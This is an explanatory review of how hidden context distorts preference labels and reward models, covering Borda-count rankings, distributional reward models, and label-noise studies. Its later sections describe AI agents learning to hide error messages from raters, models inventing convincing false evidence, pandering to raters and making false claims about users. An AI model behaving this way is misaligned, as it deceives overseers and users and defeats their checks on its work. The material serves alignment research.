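The 18.6% figure needs a baseline, because removing any group of raters can flip close votes. MIT's article *Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* reports that removing a tiny fraction of users' votes can change which model ranks first. A useful baseline would be the share of verdicts that flip when a researcher removes the same number of raters at random. A flip also doesn't show which verdict was right. Consistent raters may have clearer views about harm, or they may apply a simple rule, such as treating every request about reactors as dangerous.

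Missing context can also make a single rater inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who scored a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" as 87 one time and 54 another. They suggest that the reply seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. But the rater may also have imagined a different person asking each time, perhaps a student preparing for a debate and then a worried parent. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* who changed many of their choices after three days could have done the same.

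Asking the same raters to judge the same outputs again, with and without extra information, would help to separate the two explanations.

| Test | If raters lack a fact | If raters have no stable preference |
|---|---|---|
| **Give them a relevant fact** | Ratings move in the direction the fact implies | Ratings show no consistent change, or follow whatever the fact brings to mind |
| **Give them an irrelevant fact** | Ratings stay about the same | Ratings may move as much as they do with a relevant fact |
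| **Repeat the comparison with the relevant fact in view** | Each rater mostly repeats their choice | Raters still often change their choice |

Supplying an irrelevant fact serves as a control, because people who form opinions on the spot may respond to any new detail. If learning a user's favourite colour changed ratings as much as learning their blood pressure did, a change in ratings after supplying context would not show that the context had corrected an error.

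Each explanation is probably true of some tasks. It seems unlikely that any fact about the user would justify scoring a greeting 10 one day and 100 the next, whereas the safety of medical advice plainly depends on the patient. The available data cannot show how common each problem is in preference labels, because Malaviya and colleagues varied the context but showed each person only one condition, while Ghafouri and colleagues analysed repeated ratings without varying the context.

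## What a reward model learns when context is missing

Missing context distorts a reward model's scores, whether the raters lack it or only the reward model does. The usual accuracy tests may not detect this distortion.

### Random error and shared error

In the homework example, 70% of informed raters preferred the hint to the full solution. If a fraction e of their labels flips at random, the hint's recorded share becomes:

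0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (0.7 − 0.5)

The hint is still preferred more than half the time as long as e is below one half. With e = 0.3, its share is 58%, which is 8 points above an even split instead of 20. The developer needs roughly six times as many labels to measure this smaller lead equally well, because the number required increases by a factor of (20/8)².

Experiments with artificial noise are consistent with this. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) generated 300,000 noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from their noiseless versions. The reward still followed the predicted trend, though the researchers suspect that averaging out the noise takes more samples. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 84.3% on a standard test when trained on clean labels, 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random, and 75.7% when half were.

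Errors that raters share do not average out, and even small ones can matter. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, a shared bias raises how often raters prefer an output from 50% to 53%, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.12 in the Bradley-Terry model.

Training the policy can turn a small gap into a large change in behaviour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the formula for an ideally trained policy:

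probability after training ∝ probability before training × exp(β × score)

A larger β weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model. If two outputs start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.12, β = 10 gives the higher-scoring output 77% of their combined probability.

### When only the raters see the prompt

In the pharmacist example, 320 of the mixed pairs (one detailed answer and one leaflet answer) came from pharmacists and 855 from other users. Raters who see the hidden prompt therefore choose the detailed answer 27% of the time. A reward model that does not receive the prompt has to give each answer a single score. The best fit for the detailed answer's score minus the leaflet's is:

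ln(320 / 855) ≈ −0.98

This gap applies to every user, including the pharmacists. The policy does receive the hidden prompt, and before training it gives pharmacists detailed dosages 80% of the time. By the formula above, that rate falls to 60% with β = 1 and 17% with β = 3. The chatbot becomes less useful to pharmacists even though no rater made a mistake.

If the prompt were hidden from raters as well as the reward model, raters would choose the leaflet in every mixed pair, and the fitted gap would keep growing until something in the training procedure limited it. Showing raters the prompt therefore improves the labels, but the reward model still scores the leaflet higher for pharmacists unless it receives the prompt too.

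### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, when hidden context affects the labels, a reward model trained on unlimited data ranks outputs by their *Borda count*. An output's Borda count is the probability that a rater prefers it to another output, averaged over all the alternatives. The name comes from a voting method in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it.

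Fitting a reward model stops when each output's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, matches its actual win rate. Raising an output's score raises its predicted win rate, so an output that wins more often must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this argument to the mathematician Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to hidden context.

Their example of the college-admissions chatbot shows why this matters. Suppose that 80% of the students come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant. The information wins 20% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it 1.39 below the other content. Now suppose the information is worth +10 to a low-income student, who may not be able to afford college without it, and −1 to a high-income student, who has to skip a paragraph. If the other content is worth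 0 to everyone, the information's average value is higher, at 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2. The reward model still ranks it lower because a comparison records which option a student prefers but not by how much.

Many developers also reduce the labels for each pair to a majority vote before training. If three randomly chosen students judge each pair, low-income students form a majority only 10% of the time, so the share of labels favoring the information falls from 20% to 10%.

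The Borda count can depart from the average value even when the majority agrees with the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with a set of numbers that could describe three answers to the same question:

| Answer | Value to users | Average value | Wins against the other two | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A, tailored to some users** | 10 to 60% of users, 0 to the rest | 6 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
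| **B, a good general answer** | 3 to 90% of users, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 40% against A, 90% against C | 65% |
| **C, a stock answer** | 2 to everyone | 2 | 40% against A, 10% against B | 25% |

Answer A has the highest average value and beats each of the others head to head, but the reward model scores B highest because B beats C so often. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a general tendency of the Borda count to favour broadly acceptable options over divisive ones. An answer tailored to a hidden prompt is divisive because it is excellent under that prompt and poor under others.

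The ranking also depends on which answers are in the comparison pool. Without C, answer A would win. Language models often produce many near-copies of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues proved that adding such copies can change the scores of unrelated answers. They proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble many others.

The theorem assumes that every output can have any score, independently of the others. Real reward models compute all their scores with the same parameters, which lets them score new outputs but can introduce further errors. According to one result in the survey by Halpern and colleagues, a reward model that adds up fixed features of a text can score one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first.

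### When comparisons cannot reveal the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that preference learning ranks outputs by their average value if hidden context shifts each output's value independently and with the same spread, and the shifts follow a reasonably ordinary distribution. Raters' passing moods might come close to meeting these conditions, but hidden prompts do not, because they change the value of some outputs much more than others. A detailed dosage can help a pharmacist or harm someone else, while the leaflet sentence is worth the same to both.

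No method of analysing the same comparisons can solve the problem in general. The proof uses two outputs, a and b, and two equally common hidden contexts. Output a is always worth 0. In one case, b is worth 3 in the first context and −1 in the second, averaging +1. In another case, b is worth 1 and −3, averaging −1. Raters prefer b half the time in both cases, so the data are identical. An algorithm that uses only the comparisons must rank a and b the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

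Numerical ratings would avoid this in principle, because ordinary regression would recover the average if raters could state each output's value on a common scale. But developers do not always want the average, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Raters may also use a scale differently from one another or inconsistently.

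Halpern and colleagues describe less demanding additions. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each rater can show how preferences vary across the population, which one comparison each cannot show. The time a rater takes to choose may indicate how strong the preference is. These methods help most when the hidden context is the rater's own identity, because it stays the same across comparisons. A hidden system prompt can change with every conversation, so a second label from the same rater on a different conversation provides little information about the prompt.

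An even split is also ambiguous because it could come from lasting differences between raters, from near-ties that a forced choice conceals, or from both. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines which of these explains disagreement in binary data.

### Scoring outputs with a distribution

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*. The reward model gives each output a range of possible values instead of a single score. In the simpler version, it estimates a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each output, and predicts:

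P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. When a wins a comparison, the training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. If a's mean is 1, b's mean is 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that a wins 76% of the time. Raising a's standard deviation to 3 lowers this to 62%.

The three answers in the table show how comparisons can reveal a wide spread. B beats C 90% of the time and A beats B 60% of the time, so ordinary Bradley-Terry scores would predict that A beats C 93% of the time, but it does so only 60% of the time. A large standard deviation for A helps explain why it does no better against C than against the stronger B.

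A second version, called categorical, divides the possible values into evenly spaced steps and estimates a probability for each. It can represent an output that is very good in one context and very bad in another without assuming a bell curve.

The estimates also provide a measure of how much hidden context affects a dataset:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within outputs)

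If r² is 1, the text the reward model receives explains all the variation in value. A lower r² suggests that something missing from the text affects the labels. Even unlimited labels would not necessarily bring r² to 1, because it reflects missing facts rather than a shortage of data.

A developer can also use the distribution for *risk-averse* scoring, which ranks each output by a value near the bottom of its range, such as the 1st percentile. For a bell curve, that is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. Suppose a detailed dosage answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while a leaflet answer has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The leaflet answer ranks higher despite its lower mean, because its 1st percentile is −1.17, compared with −3.66 for the detailed answer.

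### A test with two conflicting standards

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters judged responses in one part by helpfulness and honesty, and in the other by harmlessness. When a developer combines the parts without recording which standard applied, the standard becomes hidden context. The raters knew which standard they were applying, so the experiment concerns information the reward model lacks, not mistaken inferences by raters.

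The researchers trained reward models based on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and used them to score 187 pairs of existing responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair contained one safe and one harmful response.

| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
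| **Standard** | Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| **Standard** | Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| **Standard** | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| **Mean and variance** | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| **Mean and variance, risk-averse** | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| **Categorical** | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| **Categorical, risk-averse** | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained only on helpfulness often scored the harmful response higher because that response answered the question, while the safe one was a refusal. The model trained only on harmlessness rarely did this, but it was no better than chance at identifying which ordinary answers were helpful. Training on both sets of labels produced a compromise that still scored the harmful response higher in 47 of the 187 pairs. The risk-averse categorical model reduced this to 25.

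Both distributional models did worse than the standard one until the researchers used the cautious scores. The r² measure worked as intended. For the mean-and-variance model, it was 0.89 on the helpful labels, 0.77 on the harmless ones and 0.53 on the two combined. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a chatbot with these reward models, so the table shows which responses training would have encouraged, not how a trained chatbot behaved.

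Caution suits jailbreaks because a harmful answer is much worse than an unnecessary refusal. But it would not get dosages to pharmacists or Pell Grant information to students. With the values assumed earlier, the Pell Grant information is worth −1 to most students and the other content is worth 0 to everyone, so a reward model that scores by the bottom of the range would still favor leaving the information out.

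The method also depends on disagreement. If raters see the tutoring instruction in some comparisons but not in others, their labels conflict and the estimated spread may grow. But if no rater ever sees it and all of them prefer the full solution, the reward model would wrongly score that solution higher, with a small estimated spread because the labels agree.

### Later methods

Comparisons alone cannot establish how large the estimated spread is in absolute terms, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* by adding two labels for each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response exceeds the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the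 time, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation about 1.

Fang and colleagues obtained these labels from other reward models and from language-model judges. Their method outperformed the alternatives they tested on four datasets with divided preferences, including when they used it to train a policy. But if the judges lack the same context that the raters lacked, the extra labels may repeat the raters' mistake.

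*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model whose distributions can have several peaks. The model produced several peaks more often when repeated human ratings of a response disagreed strongly.

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, instead learn a set of reward models. They object that a separate distribution for each output doesn't record who prefers what. Suppose outputs A and B are each worth 1 to one group of users and 0 to another, while C is worth 0 to the first group and 1 to the second. If the groups are equally large, all three outputs have the same distribution. Yet giving everyone A and then B benefits only the first group, whereas giving everyone B and then C benefits both.

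Their method starts with many random candidate models and puts the preference labels in random order. It keeps the candidates that agree with the first label, then those that also agree with the second, and continues until one candidate or no label remains. If no remaining candidate agrees with a label, the method skips it. Repeating this with new orders selects candidates that satisfy different combinations of labels. The method then makes small random changes to the selected candidates and begins again. The goal is a *Pareto-optimal* set, meaning here that each model satisfies some preference that none of the others does.

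On the jailbreak test, the average score across the set favoured the harmful response in 17.6% of cases, compared with 25.1% for the standard model. A cautious version that used the 10th percentile reduced this to 15.0%. The risk-averse categorical model did slightly better at 13.4%, a difference of only three of the 187 pairs.

For hidden prompts, such a set could include one model that suits pharmacists and another that suits everyone else. Someone would still have to decide which one applies. In simulations, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues do this with a small sample of the group's preferences. Their proof that the set contains the best model for each group also assumes labels without noise. If half the raters miss the tutoring instruction, the method may treat their mistake as a second group's legitimate preference.

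### Context that always comes with the same prompts

A reward model can sometimes infer the missing context from the text, much as a Bayesian rater would. Siththaranjan and colleagues found this when they first trained on the original HH-RLHF labels. Most prompts in the helpful part were harmless requests, while most in the other part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so the reward models learned to recognise the kind of prompt and apply the matching standard. To keep the standard hidden, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 applied the same standard as the original raters, it agreed with them only 63% of the time.

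Relying on such clues is risky because they may stop working with new users. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe the problem in causal terms. Medical experts tend to ask specialised questions and like technical answers. If the users who write the prompts also rate the answers, a reward model may learn that specialised questions call for jargon, whoever asks them. The user's expertise is a *confounder*, a hidden cause of both the question and the preference.

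Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the relabelled HH-RLHF data to test whether giving the reward model the standard as an input would solve this. They trained each model on 30,000 comparisons and varied how often the standard matched the kind of prompt. The harmlessness standard, for example, matched prompts written to provoke harm.

When the two always matched in training, the basic model was right in 64.1% of matching test cases but only 54.9% of mismatched ones. When they were unrelated in training, it was right in 60.9% of matching cases and 60.0% of mismatched ones. A more elaborate design had a separate output for each standard and a penalty for internal features that revealed which standard applied. It raised accuracy on mismatched cases from 55.9% to 58.9% when the two matched 90% of the time in training, but it did not help when they always matched.

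Giving the reward model the system prompt may not be enough. If tutoring instructions and homework questions always appear together in the data, the model cannot learn which of the two makes a hint the better answer. The developer would need labels for similar questions under different system prompts.

Reward models also pick up misleading signals from ordinary features of the text. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations designed to isolate features such as flattery and length. These features correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences but at −0.12 with people's.

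### What accuracy does not show

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it picks the output that raters preferred in comparisons it was not trained on. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) investigated whether raters or this kind of test would detect wrong labels.

In the human study, 50 online participants each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. For four of each participant's pairs, the page that asked them to justify their choice secretly showed the response they had rejected and stated that they had selected it. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed, and 39 people missed all four.

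In 69 of the 200 cases, participants did not mention a swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice. In another 42, their reasons fitted the response they had rejected, and in 71 the reasons were too vague to tell. These results do not mean that 91% of preferences are arbitrary or that 91% of labels are wrong. Language models classified these cases, though Wu checked the classifications by hand. The page showed only one response, whereas many rating tools keep both in view. The study still suggests that asking raters to explain their choices is a weak check on the labels, because people can sincerely defend a choice they did not make.

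Language-model judges were better at noticing when their choice was misreported, but they were easier to sway. When Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had chosen the response they had actually rejected, nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time. When Wu instead called the rejected response much better and asked them to reconsider, the median model gave in 91% of the time.

Wu then swapped different shares of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF at random, trained reward models on the results and tested them on the original test labels. The figures for the smaller of two models, with 86 million parameters, were:

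| Training labels swapped | Fall in test accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 0.9 points | 11% |
| **30%** | 4.5 points | 20% |
| **50%** | 17.4 points | 44% |

Accuracy can stay almost the same while many rankings change, because the new errors and the corrections nearly cancel out. With 10% of labels swapped, about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right.

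The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster than accuracy fell. It halved when Wu swapped about 16% of the labels for the small model and 33% for a 2-billion-parameter model. Random error normally has this effect, so part of the stability in accuracy is real robustness. But a smaller gap gives the policy a weaker signal.

Errors did more damage when Wu concentrated them on pairs with similar scores. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps changed the ranking of 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed those with the largest gaps. Real errors are also unlikely to be evenly spread. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that raters tend to disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. Mistakes caused by a hidden system prompt would cluster where the prompt changes which answer is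 better.

To test how bad labels affect the choice of outputs, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Wu then took the response each reward model scored highest and scored it again with the model trained on the original labels. That model's own picks scored 0.335 higher than a random response. When half the training labels were swapped, the reward model's picks were no better than random, even though the scores it gave them still rose as it had more responses to choose from. It had learned to favour longer responses, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between length and score.

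Wu's test could detect some of the damage because its labels were cleaner than the training labels. A developer whose raters never see the system prompt usually lacks cleaner test labels, because the same raters label the test set. In the pharmacist example, they would choose the leaflet in every mixed pair. A reward model that always scores the leaflet higher would then be 100% accurate on those test pairs, although the detailed answer is better in 27% of them.

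## What models learn to do when raters cannot see the conditions

A policy trained on mistaken labels can do more than reproduce the raters' mistakes, because it also influences the evidence they judge. Some conditions are outside its control, such as whether a chatbot's user is a pharmacist. But an agent that installs software can control whether its error messages appear in the log. If raters reward clean logs, the agent may learn to keep errors out of the log instead of avoiding them.

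### How training rewards appearances

Lang and colleagues describe this problem mathematically. As an agent works, its surroundings pass through a sequence of states, such as "driver installed" or "installation failed". Each sequence has a true value, based on how the rater would judge it if they knew everything that happened. The agent sees the states, but the rater sees only observations, such as lines in a log. Different states can produce the same observation.

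The rater therefore forms a belief, which assigns a probability to each sequence of states that could have produced the log. The log's apparent value is the probability-weighted average of those sequences' true values. When the rater compares two logs, the choice follows the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the logs' apparent values. Standard training treats the rater as having seen everything, so with unlimited labels the reward model learns the apparent values, and the best-scoring policy is the one whose work looks best on average.

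For any policy:

average apparent value = average true value + overestimation − underestimation

Overestimation is the average amount by which a policy's work looks better than it is, counting work that looks worse as zero. Underestimation is the same in the other direction. A policy can score higher without doing better work if raters overestimate its work more or underestimate it less.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy looks better on average and raters overestimate it more. In *overjustification*, raters underestimate the policy less, but its true value is lower. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, which leaves the supervisor better informed but leaves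 no time to plan the next steps.

Lang and colleagues prove that if training favours a policy that is not truly the best, and the best policy does not tie with it for the top score, the favoured policy must show at least one of these failures relative to the best one. The favoured policy has a higher apparent value but a lower true value, so by the formula it must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

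### Hiding error messages

In the main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then install CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics cards. The driver is worth 1 point, a working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. If the agent runs the CUDA installer normally, the log shows whether the installation succeeded. The agent can also add code that discards error messages, so that the log still shows a success but not a failure. If the agent stops after installing the driver, the log is the same as for a hidden failure.

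Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time and that hiding a failure loses 1 extra point because the rater dislikes it. A rater who sees no message about CUDA thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure, so they value the silent log at −2, halfway between 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. A visible failure is worth −4, so the hidden failure is worse than the visible one but looks 2 points better to the rater.

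| What the agent does | Average true value | Average apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| **Installs CUDA with a normal log** | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| **Installs CUDA and hides errors** | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| **Stops after the driver** | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training favours the agent that hides errors, a behaviour called deceptive inflation. The normal log would score higher only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%. In general, the threshold is 5 / (5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for hiding a failure. When Lang and colleagues trained reward models on simulated raters, the agent's behaviour switched exactly at this threshold.

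### Why suspicion is not a general solution

Greater suspicion can lead to the other failure, overjustification. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing successfully. An attempt with a normal log is now worth −2.5 on average, so the agent should stop after the driver and keep its 1 point. But a rater who thinks a silent log has a 90% chance of hiding a failure values it at −4.4. Training then favours the agent that attempts the installation with a normal log, even though the attempt will probably fail, because a visible failure looks better to the rater than silence.

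Reducing the suspicion does not solve the problem, because no level of suspicion leads training to the right policy. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third, stopping is best, but hiding errors always looks better. Hiding errors leaves the same log as stopping if the installation fails, and the agent gets credit for working software if it succeeds.

In a second example, an agent has installed the programming language Python and may add NumPy, a mathematics library. By default, the log shows a failed installation but not a successful one. Success earns 5 points and failure loses 1. The agent can also produce a detailed log that confirms a success, but the user loses a point by reading it. If the installation has a 50% chance of success, the best choice is to install NumPy without the detailed log, which averages 2 points, compared with 1.5 with it.

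A rater who thinks a silent log means success 90% of the time gives it 4.5 points. Training then favours an agent that skips installing NumPy and gets credit for installing it. A rater who thinks a silent log means success only 10% of the time gives it 0.5 points, so training favours the detailed log. Training switches from one to the other at 30%. It never favours the quiet installation, however much the rater trusts silence, because skipping NumPy leaves the same log as a quiet success and avoids the risk of a visible failure.

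### Whether a Bayesian rater would escape

The proof allows the rater's belief to be any set of probabilities that add up to 1, so it covers the naive rater, the partly cursed rater and a Bayesian rater who has only a prior about how the agent behaves. It does assume that raters judge logs by their expected value, with random mistakes that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic but expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

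The exception is a Bayesian rater who also knows exactly which policy produced the output. This rater's overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so every policy's average apparent value equals its true value. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic too. Even a rater who knew the policy at first would soon be out of date, because training changes it.

In the CUDA example, a 50% suspicion might be exactly right for the agent that produced the first logs. But once the agent has learned to hide every error, a silent log always means a hidden failure. A rater who knew this would value such a log at −5, below a visible failure at −4. The developer could collect new labels from raters who know about the change, and the agent might stop hiding errors. But if raters then became less suspicious, hiding errors would again raise the agent's ratings.

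Even a rater who keeps track of how the agent behaves can reward the wrong behaviour. In another example from Lang and colleagues, an agent starts by chance in a bad, good or neutral state, and the rater cannot tell the bad state from the good one. From the bad state, the agent can go directly to the neutral state or pass through the good state on the way, which adds a little value. Only an agent that started in the bad state can take this detour, so a rater who sees it can infer the bad start.

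Suppose a bad start subtracts 10 points, a good start adds 1 and the detour adds 0.9. Half of all episodes start badly and a quarter start well. A Bayesian rater who thinks the agent takes the detour half the time after a bad start will see the direct route and infer a 50% chance of a bad start. The rater therefore values the direct route at −4.5 and the detour at −9.1. Training on these ratings teaches the agent to skip the detour, which makes its work worse but hides the bad start from the rater.

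If raters learn that the agent now always takes the direct route, they raise the chance of a bad start to two-thirds and lower the value of that route to −6.3, which still looks better than −9.1. The raters are now right about the agent's average performance, because they undervalue the good starts by as much as they overvalue the bad ones. But they compare individual episodes, and their labels still favour the direct route. They would have to compare whole policies to avoid the problem.

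A chatbot could influence what raters believe about a hidden prompt in a similar way. In the pharmacist example, an answer that begins "Since you are a pharmacist" gives raters a reason to accept detailed dosages. If the chatbot writes this only when it is true, the phrase helps raters with almost no downside. But raters cannot check the claim, so they would also reward it when the user is not a pharmacist, and training could make the false claim more common.

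### When hiding information helps the user

An agent can hide information without exploiting its raters. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants that share the user's goals. Such an assistant does well only if the user does, regardless of how good its work looks.

This changes what the assistant should do with error messages. In one example, CUDA has a 50% chance of installing, and the computer does not keep a log by default. The user can then run an experiment, gaining 1 point if CUDA works and losing 2 if it does not. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the user does nothing. With a log, the user runs it only when CUDA works, for an average gain of 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though this reveals its failures.

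But the best assistant sometimes hides information. Emmons and colleagues define *observation interference* as an action that gives the user less information than another action with the same effect on everything else. In their example, a user chooses from a list of CUDA versions, but only the assistant knows which ones work with the user's other software. If the assistant can edit the list but cannot send a message, it should remove the incompatible versions, because a user who knows about this filter learns more from the short list than from the full one.

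Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant never needs to hide anything for this reason if it can send messages freely or has no information that the user lacks. But in practice, messages take time to read and users may misunderstand them. In a simulated game where a user chose among five products, hiding some became more worthwhile as the assistant's private information increased. When the assistant had none, each hidden product lowered the average result.

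The assistant can also hide details to make a choice easier. In one example, a command has one option worth nothing and another equally likely to be worth 1 point or 7. A manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which option is better, so the user expects the better option to be worth 4 points. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. Under their formula, the user gains an average of 3.93 points with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. This small advantage depends on the questionable assumption that, when the better option is worth only 1 point, users would still choose the worthless one 27% of the time after reading in the manual which is better.

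An assistant might also interfere to learn a user's preferences, which is harder to accept. For example, it could learn whether a user prefers one type of computer by presenting two similar machines as if they were different types and watching which one the user picks. In the model, this helps the user later, when the assistant has to choose for them, but a user who discovered the trick might still object.

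Raters cannot treat every omission as deception. An assistant that gives a short list of versions may have removed the incompatible ones, or it may not have searched properly, and a rater who sees only the list cannot tell which.

### Guessing what the rater will accept

Raters often cannot see whether a model had the source or tool it needed to answer a question. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) analyses a contest between one system that has the correct answer and another that can only guess. Each system's objective is to be chosen by the rater, and the rater's objective is to choose the informed system.

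In the basic version, answers lie on a scale from −1 to 1, and every answer is equally likely to be correct. The rater has a rough estimate and knows its maximum error, so they can rule out any answer farther from the estimate than that. If only one of the two answers remains plausible, it came from the informed system. If both remain plausible, each system is equally likely to be the informed one.

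Suppose the rater's estimate can be off by up to 0.25. A guess of 0 looks plausible 25% of the time, but a guess of 1 only 12.5% of the time, because few estimates fall near the end of the scale. If the rater flips a coin whenever both answers are plausible, the uninformed system should keep its guesses between −0.5 and 0.5. Hörner and Onuchic call this *pandering* and interpret it as a form of sycophancy, since the system chooses answers the rater is already inclined to accept.

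They show that raters can remove this incentive by favouring the more extreme answer when both are plausible. In this example, the rater would choose an answer of 1 about 92% of the time in such cases and give less extreme answers a smaller advantage. The uninformed system then wins 11.5% of the time whatever it guesses, and the informed system does best by giving the correct answer. The uninformed system still guesses, but its guesses can now cover the whole scale, as the correct answers do.

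The rater now identifies the informed system 88.5% of the time, and Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other procedure, including a longer debate, can do better. The rule never requires the rater to choose the answer they find less credible, because it applies only when the two systems are equally likely to be informed.

Some pandering can return when correct answers cluster near the middle of the scale or when one system has a better reputation. For example, if the rater starts out 60% sure that a particular system is the informed one, but that system is guessing, its guesses will stay between about −0.67 and 0.67.

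Hörner and Onuchic's model does not fit most preference data well, because the two answers in a pair usually come from the same AI model with the same tools, so both may be guesses. Favouring the more extreme answer could then reward the wilder guess. They also did not test the rule on people or chatbots. Still, their analysis suggests that how raters decide close calls matters. If raters consistently choose the safer-sounding answer when they cannot decide, they introduce a shared error that more labels will not remove.

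### Tasks that are hard to judge

An early example of a policy exploiting a hidden condition comes from robotics. Lang and colleagues cite a 2017 report by Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI in which a simulated robot hand moved between the camera and an object, and evaluators mistakenly thought it was grasping the object. A second camera angle would have revealed the mistake.

A better-known experiment with language models had a different cause. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge whether the outputs were correct. The raters did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training. On problems that both versions got wrong, they accepted far more of the wrong answers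 after training:

| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading** | Predicted human judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| **Reading** | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| **Programming** | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were barely more accurate than before, but raters' overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, which fits the definition of deceptive inflation. Between 71% and 90% of raters made more mistakes, depending on the task and reward, so the result does not come from a few careless people. The programming students also spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs.

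The trained models wrote more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence to support them. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version's program.

No conditions were hidden from these raters, who could read the whole passage or run the program on their own tests. But they had only three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, while the correct answers to the reading questions came from people with no time limit. More time would probably have helped the raters, but it would not help someone reading a log find an error message that the agent had discarded.

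The programming reward is closer to a hidden condition, because it depended only on two easy tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the models learned to mislead people mainly because the reward missed errors, whether the judgments behind it were made with too little information or too little time.

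A developer could separate these causes by training copies of the same agent on labels from different groups of raters. Some groups would see a full record of each task and others only the agent's log, and each group would have either a short or a generous time limit. If the agents trained on log-only labels hid more errors even when raters had plenty of time, the missing information would be responsible.

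### Labels that do not record a reason

Training can also reinforce bad behaviour even when raters see everything relevant and choose the better output, because a label does not record why they chose it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrate this in *Alignment Tampering*. They first trained a model to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either good answers that included the word "AI" or poor answers that did not.

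GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers by how helpful and harmless they were. In 41% of the resulting preference pairs, only the preferred answer contained "AI", and in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. A survey of human raters gave similar figures of 36% and 1.3%. GPT-4.1 did not favor the word itself, since it chose the answer without "AI" 79% of the time when two answers were otherwise similar.

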